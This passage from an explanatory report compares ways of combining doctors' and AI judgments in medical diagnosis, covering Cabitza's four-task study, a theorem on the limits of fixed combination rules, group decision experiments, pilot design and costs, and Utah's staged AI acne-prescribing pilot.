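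Old images with confirmed diagnoses would avoid that problem. No patient depends on the answer, the feedback is right, and the hospital can include rare fractures that a doctor might not otherwise see for years. But such practice could maintain doctors' ability without making them try as hard in the clinic.

Cognitive forcing could build some of the practice into ordinary work, but de Jong warns that professionals who think critically only when the software prompts them may come to depend on the prompts. A beginner may need the AI to withhold its answer, while an expert finds that tedious. A system that adapts to these differences has to estimate how competent each person is. To test whether the prompts preserve skill, researchers would have to measure how people perform without the AI or the prompts.

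## Can one protocol be best for every task?

One protocol probably can't be best for every task. In a comparison across four medical tasks, the tie-breaker protocol was the most accurate on three and came fourth of five on the other. A theorem also shows that any fixed rule for combining a person's probabilities with an AI's will backfire on some tasks, unless it always follows the person or always follows the AI. An organization therefore has to find out which protocol suits its own people, AI and cases, and a pilot can measure most of what it needs to know.

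### Four medical tasks

Cabitza and colleagues compared their five classes of protocol using doctors' diagnoses of past cases in online questionnaires.

| Task | Participants | Cases | Protocols the participants used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 14 radiologists | 240 | AI-first and human-first |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 44 cardiology residents and specialists | 20 | AI-first or human-first |
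| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 16 orthopedists | 18 | Human-first |
| Bowel disease on endoscopy videos | 256 specialists and trainees | Up to 90 | Human-first |

The MRI and ECG data come from the experiments described in the section on who should answer first. Nobody worked under a tie-breaker protocol, so the researchers simulated it by repeatedly drawing participants' unaided answers at random.

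| Accuracy | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The tie-breaker led on the MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy videos, but we can't tell whether it would have beaten AI-first on the X-rays or the videos. AI-first led by a wide margin on the ECGs, but the group that used it may have been more skilled to begin with.

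The conclusion that no protocol is best for every task holds even without that doubtful figure. The AI alone would still have beaten the tie-breaker on the ECGs by seven points. When people are right 54% of the time, a tie-breaker does better than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below 58%, and here it was 70%.

The differences are less certain than the paper suggests. Cabitza and colleagues report that the tie-breaker was significantly better than every other protocol on the MRI scans and endoscopy videos. But they calculated its margin of error from the number of simulation runs, so more runs would have made the margin as small as they liked. The number of doctors and cases limits the evidence. With only 18 X-rays, each image accounts for more than five percentage points of accuracy. The AI's accuracy on the endoscopy videos is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 80%, 82%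 and 84% in different places.

The tie-breaker also takes more work. The first participant and the AI disagreed on 39% of the X-rays, so the protocol would need 139 readings for every 100 images. Human-first was only one point less accurate and needs no second doctor, so a hospital could reasonably prefer it.

### A chart for choosing a protocol

Cabitza and colleagues designed a chart to help hospitals choose a protocol without trying all five. It has three inputs: people's accuracy without AI (H), the AI's accuracy (AI) and appropriate reliance (AR), which is meant to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. For each combination of the three, the chart shows which protocol has the highest estimated accuracy.

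| Protocol | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | H |
| Full replacement | AI |
| Tie-breaker | H·AI + (1 − H)·AI·H + H·(1 − AI)·H |
| AI-first | AR or AI, whichever is higher |
| Human-first | H·AI + [H·(1 − AI) + (1 − H)·AI]·AR |

The first term in the human-first formula covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The part in square brackets is how often exactly one of them is right, and AR is meant to be the share of those disagreements that the person settles correctly. The formulas assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

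For the MRI scans, H was 76%, AI was 80% and AR was 27%. The formulas give 87% for the tie-breaker, 80% for AI-first and 70% for human-first, so the chart recommends the tie-breaker. Its recommendation matched the most accurate protocol on all four tasks. According to the paper, the recommended protocol's estimated accuracy was within five percentage points of its observed accuracy on every task.

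This is a weak test because the inputs came from the same participants and cases as the results, and because it checks only the estimate for the winner. The next table shows the estimates from the formulas for all three ways of combining people and AI, using the paper's inputs.

| Estimated / observed accuracy | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 80% / 84% | 84% / 82% | 78% / not tested | 84% / not tested |
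| Human-first | 70% / 77% | 78% / 66% | 77% / 88% | 80% / 80% |
| Tie-breaker | 87% / 87% | 64% / 63% | 88% / 89% | 88% / 85% |

The formula estimates tie-breaker accuracy well, but its human-first estimates are off by 7 to 12 points on three of the four tasks and rank the tasks in the wrong order. It predicts slightly higher human-first accuracy on the ECGs than on the X-rays, but the observed accuracy was 22 points lower on the ECGs. Matching the observed results would require an AR of about 58% for the ECGs instead of 84%, and about 78% for the X-rays instead of 45%.

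Part of the problem is that the paper defines AR as a share of all cases, while the formula needs a share of disagreements. The doctor from the earlier examples settles 187 of her 344 disagreements with the AI correctly, which is 54% of the disagreements but only 19% of all 1,000 images. The formula gives her actual accuracy of 79.5% when AR is 54%, but it gives 67% when AR is 19%, which would mean that she does much worse with advice than alone. The paper's AR also counts some cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, so it can rise without any answers being corrected.

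The AI-first formula is flawed in a different way because it implies that people who see the AI's answer will always be at least as accurate as the AI, so replacing them with the AI could never improve accuracy. The meta-analyses described earlier show that people with AI advice have often been less accurate than the AI alone in experiments. A hospital with a very accurate AI could therefore make more errors by following the chart than by using the AI alone.

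So the chart is useful mainly for judging the tie-breaker, which doesn't depend on AR. For example, if doctors are right 85% of the time and a hospital wants 90%, an AI that is right about 70% of the time would be enough, as long as everyone's errors are independent. For AI-first and human-first, a hospital would do better to measure the final accuracy directly. Measuring AR requires a human-first pilot, which already shows how accurate human-first is.

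When two protocols are about equally accurate, as on the X-rays, Cabitza and colleagues would choose human-first to protect doctors' skills. They rate it as less likely than AI-first to cause deskilling or dependence on the AI, and replacement as the most likely to cause either. They based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and no experiment has yet confirmed that human-first leaves people more skilled than AI-first.

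### Why no fixed rule is always safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that no rule in one broad class works for every task, which the results from the four tasks alone could not establish.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a calibrated probability, one that matches the actual rate. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer and is judged only by its share of right answers. The rule could average the probabilities, follow the more confident partner or do something more complicated. Any rule that is never less accurate than the worse partner, on any possible set of cases, must essentially always follow the same partner.

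An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a hospital averages the two probabilities and answers "fracture" if the result is above 50%. It receives these 17 X-rays:

| Images | Truth | Doctor's probability of a fracture | AI's probability of a fracture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Fracture | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Fracture | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Both partners are calibrated. Of the five images that the doctor puts at 40%, two are fractures, and of the 15 that the AI puts at 80%, 12 are fractures. The rule answers "fracture" every time and gets 14 right, as does the AI alone. The doctor alone gets 15 right, because she clears the three healthy wrists of those five and misses only the two fractures.

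A second batch of 17 images could swap the doctor's and the AI's scores, so that the AI gets 15 right and the doctor and the rule each get 14. Over all 34 images, the doctor and the AI would each get 29 right alone, while the rule would get 28.

Peng and colleagues show how to build such a set of cases against any rule that doesn't always follow the same partner. Any such rule overrules the doctor for some pair of probabilities and the AI for some other pair. They construct one batch of cases around each pair, then combine the two.

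The rule fails because calibration describes each partner separately. In this example, the wrist is always healthy when one partner says 40% and the other says 80%, but nobody could tell that from either number. A hospital with records of both partners' predictions and the confirmed diagnoses could discover the pattern, answer "no fracture" for those pairs, and get all 34 right.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out methods that learn from such records, including learning to defer and the confidence weights described earlier. It also doesn't apply when the partners' errors are known to be independent, which is what makes majority votes work in theory. The agreement protocols described earlier avoid the problem by requiring each partner to stay calibrated after taking the other's prediction into account. If the score is squared error instead of the share of right answers, averaging the partners'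 probabilities never does worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when a question has more than two possible answers.

There is also an exception for certainty. A rule can safely follow the AI unless the doctor is completely certain, or follow the doctor unless the AI is completely certain. This suggests giving one partner the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. Certainty here means never being wrong, so if a doctor is right 97% of the time when she feels certain, overruling the AI in those cases could still do harm.

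The theorem describes the worst possible case and doesn't estimate how often such cases occur. In Cabitza's comparison, every combination tested was at least slightly more accurate than its less accurate partner. The theorem is therefore not evidence that working with AI is likely to fail in a hospital. But even well-calibrated confidence scores from both partners don't guarantee a good combination, so the hospital has to check how the two behave together.

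### When a group decides

The best protocol may also depend on how many people take part. In an experiment by Natali, Marconi and colleagues (*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*), 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles, with 22 students working alone and 24 in groups of four. A simulated chatbot gave the correct answer to 13 of the puzzles (68%). Its first nine answers were all correct, so the students had reason to trust it before it started making mistakes.

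Every student first spent a minute answering alone. Students working individually then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to give a final answer. Some groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss the puzzle. Other groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute.

| | Before discussion or AI | Final accuracy |
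|---|---|---|
| Individuals with AI | Not reported | 69% |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer before discussion | 58% | 79% |
| Groups that discussed first | 50% | 75% |

The groups did better than the individuals, but the experiment can't show whether it is best for a group to see the AI's answer before or after discussion. The paper mentions six groups, although its statistics are consistent with seven, three in one arrangement and four in the other. The groups that saw the answer first also started eight points ahead and had twice as long to consider the AI's advice. None of the three arrangements was significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

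Natali and colleagues' results suggest that the AI's answer improved people's performance more than discussion with peers did, although they conclude that discussion was the most powerful way to improve it. In the groups that discussed first, a minute of discussion raised accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and a further minute with the AI's answer raised it to 75%. Some of the second gain may have come from the extra discussion, but before they saw the AI's answer, these groups were less accurate than individuals who had its help.

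Groups also require more labor. In this experiment, using four people instead of one raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. In the earlier simulations, the tie-breaker gained an average of about three points over advice while using at most half an extra person per case. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a hospital considering group discussion should at least compare it with a second independent reading.

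### What to measure in a pilot

A hospital can begin by having the AI and at least two doctors judge the same local cases separately. The cases need confirmed diagnoses and should include the usual mix of easy and hard ones. The answers show how accurate each is alone and how often they are wrong on the same cases. The hospital can then use those answers to simulate the tie-breaker before anyone uses it.

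For yes-or-no questions, there is a quick way to estimate the overlap of errors:

share of cases both get wrong = (agreement + 1 − H − AI) / 2

On the X-rays in Cabitza's study, the orthopedists were right 79% of the time, the AI was right 78% of the time, and they agreed on 61% of the answers. They were therefore both wrong on only about 2%, compared with nearly 5% if their errors had been independent. This helps explain why human-first and the tie-breaker did so well there. But with so few images, the small overlap in errors could easily be luck.

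Reliance has to be measured with people who see the advice. Reliance rates measured under human-first may not carry over to AI-first, so a hospital considering both protocols should try both, with each doctor using each protocol on different cases.

The pilot also has to be large enough to detect differences between protocols. If an AI gets 80% of 100 images right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is larger than most of those differences. With 1,000 images, it is about 2.5 points. Comparing protocols on the same images helps, because then no protocol scores lower just for being tested on harder images.

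Next, the hospital has to put a price on people's time and on mistakes. The table below uses the doctor and AI from the earlier examples, and assumes that each reading costs $10, all mistakes are equally costly and the AI is free. Under delegation, the AI decides the 700 images on which it is more confident, and the doctor reads the other 300.

| Protocol for 1,000 X-rays | Right | Readings | Total cost if a mistake costs $100 | Total cost if a mistake costs $1,000 |
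|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 760 | 1,000 | $34,000 | $250,000 |
| AI alone | 800 | 0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Human-first | 795 | 1,000 | $30,500 | $215,000 |
| Tie-breaker | 869 | 1,344 | $26,540 | $144,440 |
| Delegation, informative confidence | 872 | 300 | $15,800 | $131,000 |
| Delegation, uninformative confidence | 788 | 300 | $24,200 | $215,000 |

If the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, delegation is cheapest whether a mistake costs $100 or $1,000. If it isn't, the AI alone is cheapest at $100 and the tie-breaker is cheapest at $1,000, with the switch at about $195. So even with the same doctor, AI and images, the best protocol can change with the cost of a mistake.

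The best protocol for the hospital can change after the pilot. If the doctors' unaided accuracy falls from 76% to 70%, the tie-breaker's lead over the AI alone shrinks from about seven points to less than three, which may no longer justify the extra readings. The hospital should therefore test doctors without AI before it introduces the system and regularly afterward, and retest the AI whenever the developer updates it or the mix of patients changes.

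### Loosening a protocol in stages

An organization doesn't have to settle on one protocol at the start. Utah, for example, has allowed the company Nolla Health to let an AI write first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer questions and scan their face with a phone, and the AI proposes a treatment. The one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026 and covers mild to moderate acne (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The AI handles only treatments applied to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle other drugs.

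ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral to a clinician |

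The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The pilot starts close to AI-first, since physicians approve a prescription that the AI has already written. It then moves to replacement with checks afterward.

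The stages limit how many patients a bad system could harm before someone notices, but meeting the targets is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as about 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can kill.

Physicians' agreement with the AI also doesn't show that the AI is accurate, because a physician who sees its prescription first may anchor on it and approve a treatment she wouldn't have chosen herself. The company could check for anchoring by having physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before they see the AI's.

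The monthly sample may also be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI writes 500 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain no wrong prescription in about 60% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the wrong prescriptions that the sample misses, but not those that are harmless but ineffective. The weekly patient check-ins that KSL describes are a better way to find those.

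The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company settles some questions about responsibility that replacement raises. The company is fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement relaxes certain rules for twelve months but specifies that this is not a state endorsement.

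A hospital could use similar stages for wrist X-rays. It might start with human-first on every image, then let the AI decide the kinds of images on which it has proved reliable, while doctors keep reading a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. The hospital would also need to decide in advance when to go back a stage, such as after a new scanner, an updated model or a drop in the AI's accuracy on the sample.
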